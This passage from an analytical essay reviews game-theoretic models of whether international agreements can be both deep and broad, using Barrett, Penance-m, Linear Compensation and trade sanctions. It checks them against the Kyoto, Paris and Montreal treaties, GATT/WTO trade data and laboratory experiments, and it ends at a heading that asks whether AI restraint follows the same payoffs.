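|---|---|---|---|
| Two members, three outsiders | 1 | 2 for members, 6 for outsiders | 22 |
| All five, punishers stop cutting | 0.25 | 2.75 | 13.75 |
| All five, punishers cut slightly less | 0.7 | 7.7 | 38.5 |
| Full cooperation, which these punishments cannot sustain | 1 | 11 | 55 |

If countries would make no cuts without a treaty, the treaty's depth is the size of each member's cut. The third agreement is therefore 30 percent shallower than the two-member treaty but has three more members. All five countries prefer it, including the three that would have been free riders under the two-member treaty.

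Whether every country prefers a consensus treaty, which includes them all, to a smaller one depends on the number of countries. With only three countries and the same kind of punishment, a consensus treaty can give each country at most 4.5. The one country outside a two-member treaty would get 6, so it would prefer the smaller treaty. Mohr reports Barrett's general result that every country prefers the consensus treaty once there are enough countries.

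To get this result, Barrett had to weaken the test that a punishment must pass. The four punishers prefer 7.8 to the 7.7 they would get by returning to the treaty's normal terms. But they would do better still by making full cuts alongside A, which would give each of the five countries 11. If punishers must choose what is best for them as a group, they will not carry out this punishment, and Mohr notes that a consensus treaty then cannot exist. Under the weaker test, a broad treaty may not have to be shallow, since *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) proves that sufficiently patient countries can sustain a fully efficient treaty that includes them all.

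## Can a better-designed treaty be both deep and broad?

Barrett's limit on the number of cooperating countries arises because every other member must punish a violator, which harms the punishers too much when there are many of them. To avoid this, Froyn and Hovi (2008) suggested a strategy called Penance-*m*, in which only *m* members punish while the rest keep cutting emissions. Fujita and Takashima (2016), in *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements*, derive the conditions under which every country can join under this strategy without the treaty requiring smaller cuts.

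In the five-country pollution game, a cut costs 4 and is worth 3 to each country, so each gets 11 if all five cut. Suppose A pollutes for one period and gets 12, and the treaty names B as the only punisher. In the next period B pollutes while A, C, D and E cut. B gets 12, which is more than the 11 it would get by forgiving A, so it carries out the punishment. A gets 8, which is 3 less than if it hadn't cheated. Since A gained only 1 by cheating, it is no better off overall if δ is at least 1/3. This minimum was the same with two countries and would be the same with 200. A, C, D and E would all prefer to cancel the punishment, but under the weak test B's refusal is enough to keep it in place.

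More generally, let a cut cost *c* and be worth *d* to every country. A punisher saves *c* by skipping its own cut and loses *d* for each of the *m* cuts that the punishers skip in total, so it is willing to punish if *m* ≤ *c*/*d*. A violator gains *c* − *d* by cheating and loses *md* a period later, so it complies if *m* ≥ (*c* − *d*)/(δ*d*). Kratzsch, Sieg and Stegemann (2011), in *A Full Participation Agreement on Global Emission Reduction through Strategic Investments*, show that both conditions can hold only if *c* ≤ *d*/(1 − δ), a limit that does not depend on the number of countries.

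The table applies these rules to 150 countries when a cut is worth 1 to each of them.

| Cost of a cut | Members if all of them punish | Punishers needed for all 150 to join | Smallest δ at which all 150 can join | Gain to each if all 150 cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 150 | 149 | 0.993 | 1 |
| 100 | 101 | 100 | 0.99 | 50 |
| 50 | 51 | 50 | 0.98 | 100 |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | 0.9 | 140 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 148 |

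In Barrett's model, fewer countries join a treaty as the gains from cooperation grow. If fewer countries punish a violation, this relationship reverses, and the treaties with the largest gains are the easiest to sustain. This change also removes the odd prediction that more countries join when cuts are more expensive.

If cuts are too expensive for a treaty, Kratzsch and colleagues suggest that one country could pay for research to make them cheaper. With δ at 0.9, for example, no treaty is possible at a cost of 15, but one that includes every country is possible at a cost of 10. The country that funds the research would have to give the technology away, though, and each country would prefer that another paid.

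### How much depth patience can buy

Countries in that model either cut fully or not at all. Asheim and Holtsmark's *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* lets them choose how much to cut, and concludes that a treaty can be both deep and broad if countries are patient enough. We can calculate how patient they must be from the payoffs in Takashima's *International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions*, which have the same form as those in the earlier ten-country example.

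In that example, a country acting alone cuts 1 unit. If all ten cut 10 units, which is the best they can do together, each gets 50. If A cuts only 1 unit while the others cut 10, it gets 90.5, a gain of 40.5. In the next period A returns to 10 units, five other members punish it by cutting only 1 unit each, and the remaining four still cut 10. The total cut falls from 100 to 55. Each punisher gets 54.5, more than the 50 it would get by forgiving A. A gets 5, which is 45 less than if it had not cheated. A therefore gains nothing by cheating if 45δ ≥ 40.5, or δ ≥ 0.9.

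The general case takes three steps. Let *x* be each member's effort as a multiple of what it would do alone.

- A punisher saves (*x*² − 1)/2 in costs and loses *x* − 1 for each of the *m* punishers, including itself. It is willing to punish if *m* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2.
- A violator saves the same costs and loses *x* − 1 from its own smaller cut, which leaves a gain of (*x* − 1)²/2. It then loses *m*(*x* − 1) in the next period, so it complies if *m* ≥ (*x* − 1)/(2δ). Refusing to do penance brings the same gain and the same later loss, so it adds no further condition.
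- A suitable *m* exists only if (*x* − 1)/(2δ) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2, which means that

*x* ≤ (1 + δ)/(1 − δ)

Apart from rounding to a whole number of punishers, this is the deepest treaty that Penance-*m* can sustain. The cap is the same for ten members as for 200, but the ideal depth rises with membership, because with *N* countries the best effort is *N* times what each would do alone.

| δ | Greatest effort, as a multiple of acting alone | Punishers | Share of the possible gain that 200 countries achieve |
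|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 10 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 39 | 20 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 199 | 100 | almost 100% |

At δ = 0.5, all 200 countries can do what only three would do in the membership game. That is a large improvement on the 0.03 percent that a three-member treaty achieves, but it is still a small fraction of full depth. For 200 countries to reach full depth, the formula requires a δ of about 0.990. Because there must be exactly 100 punishers, the true requirement is 0.995, which corresponds to an interest rate of about half a percent per period.

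Slow detection lengthens each period in the model, which makes treaties shallower, just as impatience does. Fujita and Takashima point out that the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period lasted five years and that, under its accounting rules, a violation would come to light at the earliest two or three years after the period ended.

### Punishing without reducing the total

Penance-*m* is wasteful when somebody uses it, since the ten countries in the example cut their total effort almost in half to punish one of them. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, propose a rule that keeps the total constant and moves more of the work onto the violator. They call it Linear Compensation. Each country's obligation for the next period is

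target + (its own shortfall − the average shortfall) × a fixed factor

Suppose ten countries each have a target of 10 units, the factor is 2, and country A falls short by 5. The average shortfall is 0.5, so A owes 10 + 4.5 × 2 = 19 units in the next period and the others owe 9 each. The total is still 100. If A delivers its 19 units, every country's target returns to 10. When all countries benefit equally, any factor above 1/δ makes falling short unprofitable.

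This rule passes even the strong test for renegotiation. The total cut is always the best one, so no other agreement could make every country better off, whatever has happened before. All nine other countries also gain from the punishment, so there is no need to choose among them.

The rule depends on two assumptions that are hard to meet. One is that cutting an extra unit of emissions costs the same in every country, as it would if countries traded emission permits in an efficient market. The other is that obligations can grow without limit. If A contributed nothing, it would owe 28 units in the second period, 60 in the third and 119 in the fourth. By then the other nine would be entitled to emit more than the baseline from which the treaty measures cuts. Heitzig and colleagues accept that if emissions and the damage they cause have an upper bound, whether the rule can deter large shortfalls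 depends on δ and on the costs and benefits.

They also compare their rule with the one in the Kyoto Protocol, which added 1.3 units to a country's later obligation for every unit it fell short. Kyoto did not reduce other countries' obligations in return, so a country that never made up its shortfall went unpunished.

### Several small treaties

If small treaties are easier to sustain than large ones, the world could have several small ones. Asheim, Froyn, Hovi and Menz (2006) modelled two regional treaties in which only members from the violator's own region punish the violator.

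In the five-country game, A and B could form one treaty and C and D another, with E outside both. Each of the four members gets 8 and E gets 12. If A pollutes, it gets 9 in that period. In the next period, B pollutes while A, C and D cut. B prefers this to forgiving A because it gets 9 instead of 8, while A gets 5. A therefore gains 1 and then loses 3, so the threshold is again δ = 1/3. The five countries together gain 44, twice as much as with a single two-member treaty but less than the 55 they would gain if all cut.

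Takashima extends the idea to any number of coalitions under one umbrella agreement, with countries choosing how much to cut. Ten countries could form two coalitions of three members and two coalitions of two. Each country in the larger coalitions would get a payoff of 21.5, and each in the smaller ones would get 24. With only one coalition of three, each member would get 11.5 and each outsider 15.5.

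This arrangement makes cooperation broader but no deeper. Each coalition can have at most three members and counts only the benefits to them, so no country ever cuts more than three times what it would cut alone. More patience doesn't help. With 200 countries, the result is about as good as Penance-*m* at δ = 0.5.

The advantage of separate coalitions over a single treaty is that punishments are simple and do little damage to bystanders. The rules specify exactly who punishes whom. When two members of a three-country coalition punish the third, countries elsewhere lose 4, whereas each bystander loses 45 under Penance-*m* with ten countries at full depth. Takashima considers this advantage valuable when countries may break their obligations by accident. Coalitions of similar countries also avoid the payments between rich and poor members that a single treaty might require.

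### Different obligations for different members

The countries in these examples are all identical. When countries differ, a broad treaty may also be shallow because its least willing members lower the common standard. Gilligan illustrates this with eleven states that vote on a single pollution limit. If all eleven join the treaty, they adopt the limit that the sixth-strictest state prefers. If only the five strictest join, they adopt the limit that the third-strictest prefers.

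Gilligan's alternative lets each state have its own limit. One state proposes a treaty, and if any state it invited refuses, negotiations continue, possibly with a different proposer. In an example with δ = 0.98, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty, and a more reluctant fifth state would emit 2.

| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty among states 1 to 4 | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
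| State 1, which proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Including the reluctant state lowers total emissions by more than a third compared with leaving it out. States 2, 3 and 4 also cut more than they did in the smaller treaty, because they now get something from state 5 in return.

But the model assumes away free riding, as Gilligan acknowledges. State 5 would be better off if the other four went ahead without it. It signs only because its refusal would stop the whole treaty for that round, and real treaties seldom give every state such a veto. In the model, members also punish cheating by all returning to their original emissions for a time. This leaves every member worse off than under the treaty, so they would all rather cancel the punishment, and the threat would not survive renegotiation.

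Separate limits therefore solve the problem of states that want different things, but not the problem in Barrett's models, where countries that all want the same thing still leave the work to others. Some agreements also need a common rule, as a shared currency does. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a common cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, although Gilligan's argument doesn't rule out different caps for different states.

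### Trade penalties on outsiders

A country that stops cutting pollution harms countries that comply with the treaty as well as those that violate it. Gilligan notes that trade policy is different, because a state can charge one tariff on goods from members and another on goods from nonmembers. Members of a climate club cut their own emissions and use this difference to put tariffs on imports from countries that don't.

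The tariff has to reduce an outsider's payoff by more than free riding raises it. This is easy in the five-country game, because a country gains only 1 by leaving a treaty of all five, so any penalty above 1 keeps them all in.

When countries choose how much to cut, deep treaties need much larger penalties. If ten countries each cut 10 units, each receives a payoff of 50, but a country that left would receive 81.5 even after the others adjusted their cuts. The penalty for leaving must therefore exceed 31.5, which is 78 percent of what each country gains from the treaty. For 200 countries at full depth, it is 99 percent. A country that trades little with the members, or that could easily trade with other outsiders, might not lose that much. A club with weaker penalties would have to accept shallower cuts or fewer members.

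The members must also be willing to impose the tariffs. If only a few countries have joined, banning trade with outsiders would hurt the members most, by cutting them off from most of the world. Once nearly everyone has joined, the few outsiders bear most of the loss. According to Fujita and Takashima, Barrett showed in 1997 that the threat of trade sanctions can sustain full cooperation when the treaty has a minimum participation clause. Such a clause did little against free riding in the models without trade, but here it helps countries reach the point where sanctions no longer do the members more harm than good.

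The idea has been tried in practice, since the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* likewise treats a broad and deep climate treaty as possible if it can enforce both participation and compliance strongly enough. The main obstacle is political. World trade rules restrict discriminatory tariffs, with some exceptions, and Heitzig and colleagues expect governments to find trade sanctions against their own treaty partners hard to defend. They think tariffs would be more useful against countries that haven't joined.

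### Countries that look further ahead

The three-member limit is based on the assumption that a country thinking of leaving a treaty expects all the others to stay, but a farsighted country would also consider who might leave next.

If five of the ten countries have signed the only treaty on offer, each member gets 17.5. A member that left would get 21.5 if the other four stayed, but a treaty of four is unstable. One more member would leave, and the first to leave would get only 15.5 as an outsider to a treaty of three, so it does better to stay. A treaty of eight is stable for the same reason. One departure would set off others until five members remained, and the first to leave would get 29.5 instead of the 34 it gets by staying. A treaty of nine or ten is unstable because it would shrink only to eight, and a country that left would get 65.5, more than it would get by staying. The eight-member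 treaty achieves 76 percent of the possible gain, compared with 12 percent for a treaty of three.

*Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries* (Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg, 2022) applies this kind of foresight to a model of the world economy and the climate. Countries may form a single treaty that includes them all or several smaller ones. If governments are patient, the number of members in each treaty is a Tribonacci number (1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24, 44 and so on, where every number from 7 onwards is the sum of the three before it). These treaties survive renegotiation in the model.

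The weak point is the expectation that one departure would lead to others. In the ten-country example, if one member left the treaty of eight, the other seven would get 192.5 in total by staying together but only 146.5 if two more left. They would have a strong reason to look for a way to stay together, and a country that expected them to find one would leave.

*Renegotiations in the Greenhouse* (Weikard, Dellink and van Ierland, 2010) is less hopeful, finding that when countries can renegotiate a climate treaty once, the only coalition that survives consists of China and the United States. More frequent renegotiation allows larger coalitions in the early stages, because members can punish defectors, but a treaty that includes all countries remains unstable.

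### How long a treaty should last

A treaty's length also affects who joins it. Harstad starts from the hold-up problem. A country that has already invested in renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so in the next round of negotiations the others will press it to accept a stricter limit. Countries foresee this and invest less. If treaties are short and investment matters a great deal, countries can end up worse off than with no treaty. A long treaty gives them time to benefit from their investments, but it also fixes limits decades in advance, before anyone knows what they should be.

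This drawback of short treaties can help to attract members. A large coalition prefers a long treaty, but if some countries stay out, it may choose a short one in the hope that more will have joined by the next negotiation. A country considering free riding therefore has to expect a period of short treaties and low investment. This makes staying out less attractive, so the coalition can have more than three members. The remaining members would want a short treaty in that case anyway, whereas they would not want to carry out a threat to stop cutting altogether.

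This part of Harstad's analysis, however, explains why countries might join a treaty but assumes that they will keep to their emission limits for as long as it lasts. Harstad treats compliance separately and finds that green investment can help with compliance too, since a country with plenty of renewable energy gains less by breaking its promise to burn less fuel.

Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) find in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* that a treaty can start small and grow large if its signatories cooperate only partially. But in their model, broad, shallow treaties are short-lived, while narrow, deep ones last.

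Governments may also join a treaty to bind their successors. A government that cares about the climate and expects to lose the next election cannot get this benefit by free riding, however many other countries join. This can make treaties larger and more stable. The motive is weaker for deep treaties, because the more a treaty costs, the more a successor that dislikes the policy will be tempted to break or leave it.

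### Who would punish, and who would agree to this treaty?

Penance-*m* is the most direct challenge to the trade-off, but it does not specify which members are the *m* punishers. Takashima observes that members would compete for the role, because punishers do better than everyone else. In the ten-country example, punishers get 54.5 while the bystanders get 5.

The number of countries that punish A also has to be exactly five. If six did, each would get 45.5 by punishing and 50 by forgiving A, so they would rather forgive. If only four did, A would lose 36 after gaining 40.5, so it would gain by cheating at any discount factor. A treaty could solve this by listing the punishers in advance or by having members take turns. That seems feasible, but the whole agreement would then depend on a clause about which its members have opposed interests.

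Payments are a more serious problem. Each of the five punishers gains 4.5 by refusing to forgive A, so a payment of 22.5 would compensate all five. The punishment costs A and each of the four bystanders 45, so any one of them would gain by paying the punishers that amount to forgive A. If A could settle for less than the 40.5 it gained by cheating, the threat would no longer deter it. The punishers might hold out for more, and the payment would then work as a fine. Barrett's stricter requirement, that the other members should not be better off in total by forgiving, rules out this kind of punishment.

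It is also unclear why countries would choose the treaty that includes all of them. In the five-country game, E gets 11 if all five sign. If E never signs, A, B, C and D can run the same treaty among themselves, with one punisher, at the same discount factor. Each of them then gets 8 and E gets 12, so each of the five would prefer to be the one that doesn't sign.

The other four could treat E's absence as a violation, with B polluting until E joined and did its penance. E would then get 9 while it stayed out, so it would prefer to join. B would also get 9, slightly more than the 8 it gets in a treaty of four, but A, C and D would get only 5 each. They would have to accept this for as long as E refused to join, even though they could go ahead without it. Penance-*m* therefore deals much better with non-compliance than with free riding.

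Fujita and Takashima are more optimistic. In their view, repeated games turn international cooperation into a problem of choosing among possible outcomes, and countries that talk beforehand will choose one in which they all take part. Barrett's objection to the folk theorem applies here too, because cooperation often fails in practice. Linear Compensation has a similar gap. It can enforce any division of the work but doesn't help countries agree on one.

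It is also uncertain whether credible threats determine what people do. Heitzig and colleagues describe the few experiments on repeated games as inconclusive. In one type of game, people cooperated only when there were credible threats, and not always then. In other experiments, people sometimes cooperated without credible threats.

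## Do real treaties show the tradeoff?

In the models, countries struggle to make a treaty both deep and broad. Real treaties fit this prediction only partly. The two main climate treaties roughly match it, but the ozone treaty does not. Studies that compare many treaties find that demanding terms deter some countries from joining, though far fewer than the models imply.

### Kyoto and Paris

The table compares the three treaties that economists discuss most often.

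| | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) | Montreal Protocol (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 109 ratifications by 2006, but only 37 countries with binding cuts | 195 signatories; the United States left in January 2026 | About two dozen at first, 164 ratifications by 2006 |
| **Obligation** | Cut emissions by 5 percent on average | Submit a pledge that each country chooses for itself | Phase out ozone-destroying chemicals under limits that tighten over time |
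| **Main penalty** | A larger cut in the next period | None | Loss of trade with members |
| **Result** | Global emissions kept rising | Latest pledges would cut emissions by 6 percent by 2035, about a tenth of what the 1.5°C goal requires | Widely regarded as a success |

The Kyoto Protocol set legally binding emission cuts for 37 countries (Harstad 2023, *International Climate Action*). Many other countries ratified it without having to cut anything, and the United States never ratified it. Barrett complained in 1999 that the negotiators had concentrated on targets and timetables instead of first asking what kind of agreement they could enforce. The penalty for missing a target was an extra cut, which a country could avoid by postponing it indefinitely or by leaving the protocol (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim 2025, *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate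 change experiment*). Canada left before the first commitment period ended.

Under the Paris Agreement, each country decides what to pledge, and the pledges are not legally binding. Even so, the United States, one of the largest emitters, has left for the second time. Its withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, and it is due to leave the wider UN climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The models don't explain this withdrawal well. In them, a country leaves a treaty to avoid the cost of its obligations, but the United States could have stayed and pledged almost nothing. A change of government explains the withdrawal better, so even terms that require very little do not guarantee that a country will stay.

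The latest round of pledges is nearly complete. The UN's climate office analysed the plans that 154 countries, covering 71 percent of global emissions, submitted between January 2024 and August 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reports that these plans would cut emissions by 6 percent by 2035, or by 9 percent if countries also met their conditional targets. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of roughly 60 percent from 2019 levels. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme now considers it inevitable that warming will exceed that limit, at least temporarily.

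However, a treaty's depth depends on what countries would have done without it, so an ambitious treaty can still be shallow. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the November 2026 climate talks, takes a favourable view of the Paris Agreement. It notes that some projections from before the agreement put future warming above 4°C, compared with about 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their current plans. If Paris had caused that whole change, it would be a deep treaty. But the draft also mentions the large fall in the cost of renewable energy, which would have reduced emissions anyway.

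Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. The pledges therefore require little beyond what governments are already doing, although some governments may have adopted their current policies because of the Paris Agreement.

Harstad describes Kyoto as narrow but deep and Paris as broad but shallow, the contrast the models predict. But even Kyoto's 37 countries are many more than the three that many of the models allow. In Harstad's version of the membership game, a treaty can have at most 1 + 2/*w* members, where *w* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that each member's commitment gives to the benefits for other members. A weight of 1 gives the limit of three. A treaty of 37 countries requires a weight of no more than about 0.06, and one of 195 requires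 no more than about 0.01, so by this measure Kyoto was also modest, though less so than Paris.

Harstad also warns that two climate treaties are too few to teach us much. Kyoto and Paris differ in depth, but Kyoto's negotiators also set targets jointly and exempted developing countries, whereas nearly every country chose its own pledge for Paris. We can't tell which of these differences made Paris broader.

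### How Montreal became both deep and broad

The Montreal Protocol became deeper and broader at the same time. About two dozen countries joined at first, and the members later tightened the limits on ozone-destroying chemicals while most of the world signed up. Barrett explains this separately for rich and poor countries. The protocol was fairly shallow for the industrial countries, which would have wanted a ban even on their own.

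It was much deeper for a country like India, which had been planning to make and use more of the chemicals. To bring in such countries, the industrial countries set up a fund to pay for their switch to alternatives. Barrett argues that this only moved the problem of cooperation, from getting rich countries to cut their own use of the chemicals to getting them to keep paying poor countries to cut theirs.

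The protocol also banned members from trading the chemicals, or products containing them, with non-members. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India signed in 1992, when the growing membership was leaving it with fewer potential customers and it could expect payments if it joined.

Members had their own reasons to apply the trade ban. If they had cut production but kept trading freely, factories outside the treaty would have taken over their business, which economists call leakage, and the ozone layer would have gained little. Leakage makes free riding more harmful, but Barrett points out that it also makes the threat of trade restrictions believable, because members lose less by imposing them. When Russia signalled that it would break its obligations, the other members secured its compliance by hinting that they would restrict trade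 with it.

Barrett doubts that a climate treaty could easily copy this method. Only a narrow range of products contained the ozone-destroying chemicals, but making almost anything emits some greenhouse gases.

Other experts attribute Montreal's success to the interests of industry. DuPont, the leading American producer, no longer made large profits from the old chemicals because its patents had expired, and it hoped to sell replacements. On this view, climate treaties have failed mainly because fossil fuel companies have more to lose and have lobbied against them. The political scientist Jessica Green calls their influence "the first order problem".

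But companies opposed the protocol until the day it was signed and believed they had blocked it, according to Stephen Andersen, who worked on the issue at the US Environmental Protection Agency and spoke to Inside Climate News. At an event Andersen held in Montreal before the signing, they presented hardly any alternatives to the chemicals, but once the treaty existed, they found many more than they had expected. If Andersen is right, the treaty made its own obligations cheaper to meet. Models that give each cut a fixed cost leave out this possibility.

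Montreal therefore disproves the general claim that treaties can't be both deep and broad, but not Barrett's models, which describe countries that lose by cutting alone. Montreal had few such countries once the poorer ones received payments. India, for example, changed its plans a great deal but bore little of the cost. An AI limit would have the same advantage only if states wanted to hold back even while their rivals continued, or if someone compensated them for doing so.

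### Do states comply because treaties require little?

Barrett describes states' compliance with treaties as exemplary. Chayes and Chayes took this compliance as evidence that explicit punishments are unnecessary and might even do harm.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom cite the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against marine pollution, as an example of a treaty that requires little. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, by Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, quotes them as writing that the plan's members reached consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping and leaving out any means of enforcement. Pollution then increased, which could happen even if states complied perfectly with the plan.

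Both sides expect high compliance, so the overall rate cannot settle the argument. It depends instead on how states behave when a treaty requires something costly, and the examples we have mostly favour Downs and colleagues. Canada left Kyoto when its target became expensive. Departures like this also make the compliance record look better, because a state that has left no longer has obligations to break. Russia met its obligations under Montreal only after the other members threatened it.

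Trade disputes show a similar pattern. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed world trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995, panels ruled on complaints between members. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) cites figures showing that losing countries complied fully with only two-fifths of the rulings against them and ignored nearly a third. The figures probably overstate noncompliance, because countries often settle easier disputes before a panel rules.

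Barrett thinks both sides of the debate overlook participation. A treaty can have perfect compliance because the countries that would have broken it never joined. So to judge whether deeper treaties involve a tradeoff, we also need to know whether they attract fewer members.

### Do demanding treaties attract fewer members?

Bernauer and colleagues examined this tradeoff using 211 environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every country. They counted how many countries had ratified each one by 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180, and recorded whether its text contained features such as numerical targets or enforcement provisions. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the number of ratifications, adjusting for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

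| Feature of the treaty | Estimated effect on ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| A procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |
| Concerns a global or shared resource, not a national one | −45% |

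Two of these results support the models. Countries were less likely to ratify both treaties with specific targets and treaties about shared resources, where free riding is possible. But the effects are moderate. Specific targets reduced ratifications by less than a third, whereas in Barrett's models a treaty that would bring large gains might attract only 3 countries out of 150.

Bernauer and colleagues were more surprised that monitoring and enforcement provisions did not deter countries from joining, and they conclude that governments need not weaken treaties to attract members. However, they recorded only whether a treaty had such provisions, not how strong they were. They concede that most of the provisions may exist in name only, in which case countries had no reason to be deterred by them.

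The very large effect of assistance is also hard to interpret. Montreal shows that payments can bring countries in, but negotiators are most likely to offer payments when a treaty needs developing countries as members. Some of these treaties might have attracted many developing countries without the money.

Counting ratifications can also make a treaty look broader than it is. At least 72 of the 109 countries that this study counts as ratifying Kyoto had no binding cut to make. Kyoto still appears in the study as a demanding treaty with many members, because it has specific targets, monitoring and enforcement, and its 109 ratifications are well above the 64 that the statistical model predicts. Numerical targets do not make a treaty deep, since some countries might have met them without it.

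A more basic difficulty is that researchers can study only the treaties that governments wrote. If negotiators expect a deep treaty to attract few members, they may weaken or abandon it, and the deep version never enters the data. Bernauer and colleagues accept that there may be a trade-off during negotiation, and that they have probably underestimated how strongly specific targets deter countries. They reply that if negotiators designed every treaty to suit everybody, the number of ratifications would not vary so much. This variation shows that negotiators often misjudge what countries will accept, but they may still try to anticipate it.

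### Did trade rules weaken as more countries joined?

Depth is easier to measure in trade agreements, because the purpose of the GATT and the WTO was to increase trade. Bearce and colleagues used a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries will trade from characteristics such as their size and the distance between them. They estimated the agreement's depth by how much more two members traded than the model predicts for countries outside the agreement. They then checked whether this difference shrank as membership grew, using about 680,000 observations of trade between pairs of countries from 1948 to 2012.

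In their main analysis, they estimate that the GATT increased trade between members by about 20 percent when it had ten members. By 1964, when it had about 60, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The WTO increased trade by almost 50 percent when it began with 98 members in 1995, but this effect also faded, and they could no longer detect it by 2005, when the WTO had about 148 members.

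The WTO result held up in the paper's other analyses, but the GATT result was less consistent. With one alternative method, the GATT had no positive effect on trade at any size, so there was no depth to lose. With another dataset and fewer controls, its effect declined but never disappeared.

Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making. Any member could block a new agreement, and under the GATT a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. As membership grew, it became harder to ban new forms of protection, so governments that had lowered their tariffs could restrict imports in other ways. Under the WTO, a single country can no longer block a ruling, but any member can still block the appointment of appeal judges. By December 2019, repeated American vetoes had left only one judge, and hearing a case required three.

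This problem differs from the one in Barrett's models, because free riding matters less in trade than for the climate. The study shows how vetoes can weaken a large organisation, which is closer to Gilligan's argument about treaties that require all members to accept the same policy.

Other changes could also explain the decline. Membership grew in almost every period, so it is hard to separate the effect of having more members from anything else that gradually made membership less valuable. The study controlled for trends in each country's trade, but not for a general trend in the benefit of belonging.

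The talks that created the WTO are an important exception, because they made the rules deeper even though around 100 countries were involved. Bearce and colleagues attribute this to pressure from the United States and the European Community, which forced the negotiations to a conclusion after more than eight years. The next round collapsed after 14 years. Montreal is also an exception, since its limits became stricter as its membership grew. Large treaties can therefore become deeper, but this took pressure from powerful members in the WTO talks, and payments combined with trade restrictions in Montreal.

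### Pledge and review in the laboratory

Governments choose both the rules of a real treaty and whether to accept them, but an experimenter can assign different rules to similar groups of people and compare the results. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, used this method to test the central idea of the Paris Agreement, that countries will do more if others examine their pledges and performance.

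In the experiment, 195 German students played in 39 groups of five. Each student received 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip earned every member of the group €0.05. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of this loss fell steadily with each additional chip and reached zero at 100.

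A group had only 25 black chips, so it had to give up expensive red ones to avoid the loss. Once it had contributed 50 chips, each additional chip reduced the risk by two percentage points. A red chip then cost its owner €1 and returned an expected €0.45 to that player and €2.25 to the whole group. If everyone contributed all their chips, each student went home with €24, including a fixed €19 received at the start. If nobody contributed, each got €14.50. Individual payoffs could range from nothing to €38.50.

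The students first agreed on a group target, then made individual pledges, and then contributed in two stages. Neither the targets nor the pledges were binding. In some groups, the students also graded one another from 1 to 6, after the pledges, between the two stages, or at the end.

Grading raised targets and pledges but had little effect on what students gave. Contributions were highest when students knew they would be graded at the end, at 19 percent more than without grading. That difference just misses the usual standards of statistical significance (P = 0.112). Even then, the average risk of the large loss was 62 percent, compared with 84 percent without grading.

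With or without a review, average pledges were lower than the target, and average contributions were lower than the pledges. The Paris Agreement has followed the same pattern so far. Countries agreed to pursue a warming limit of 1.5°C, but their pledges for 2030 and 2035 point to 2.6°C, and their current policies to 2.7°C.

But the groups varied widely. Eleven of the 39 contributed at least 75 chips, and only one of those groups included a student who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer averaged more than one such free rider. When some students gave little at first, others responded by giving less in the second stage.

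These results may not carry over to governments. The players were students with only a few euros at stake, and they played the game for real only once, while governments review one another's pledges for decades. But cooperation was also easier in some ways, because groups were small and everyone could see exactly what the others had promised and given. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that review does no harm but needs other measures to support it.

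Del Ponte and colleagues tested fines in an experiment with 371 participants in Singapore. Participants were placed in groups of three and chose how much to produce in each of 18 rounds. Producing more raised a participant's own earnings, but it also raised the risk of a disaster that would wipe out all three members' earnings for the round. The best choice for the group was about 19 units each, which meant a one-in-three risk of disaster. If all three had considered only their own earnings, they would have produced about 26 units each, with a risk of 60 percent.

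In some groups, participants pledged to limit their production, voted on the pledges and then decided individually whether to join the agreement. Some of these groups also automatically fined members for every unit they produced above the pledge. The fine was large enough to keep production at the best level for the group if everyone joined and pledged to produce no more than that level.

Most participants joined and kept their pledges, but they pledged so little that production was no lower than in groups without an agreement. This was true even with the fine for breaking pledges, because participants could avoid it by pledging less. Downs and colleagues suspected that real treaties also have good compliance records because they require little.

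## Does AI restraint have the same payoffs as cutting pollution?

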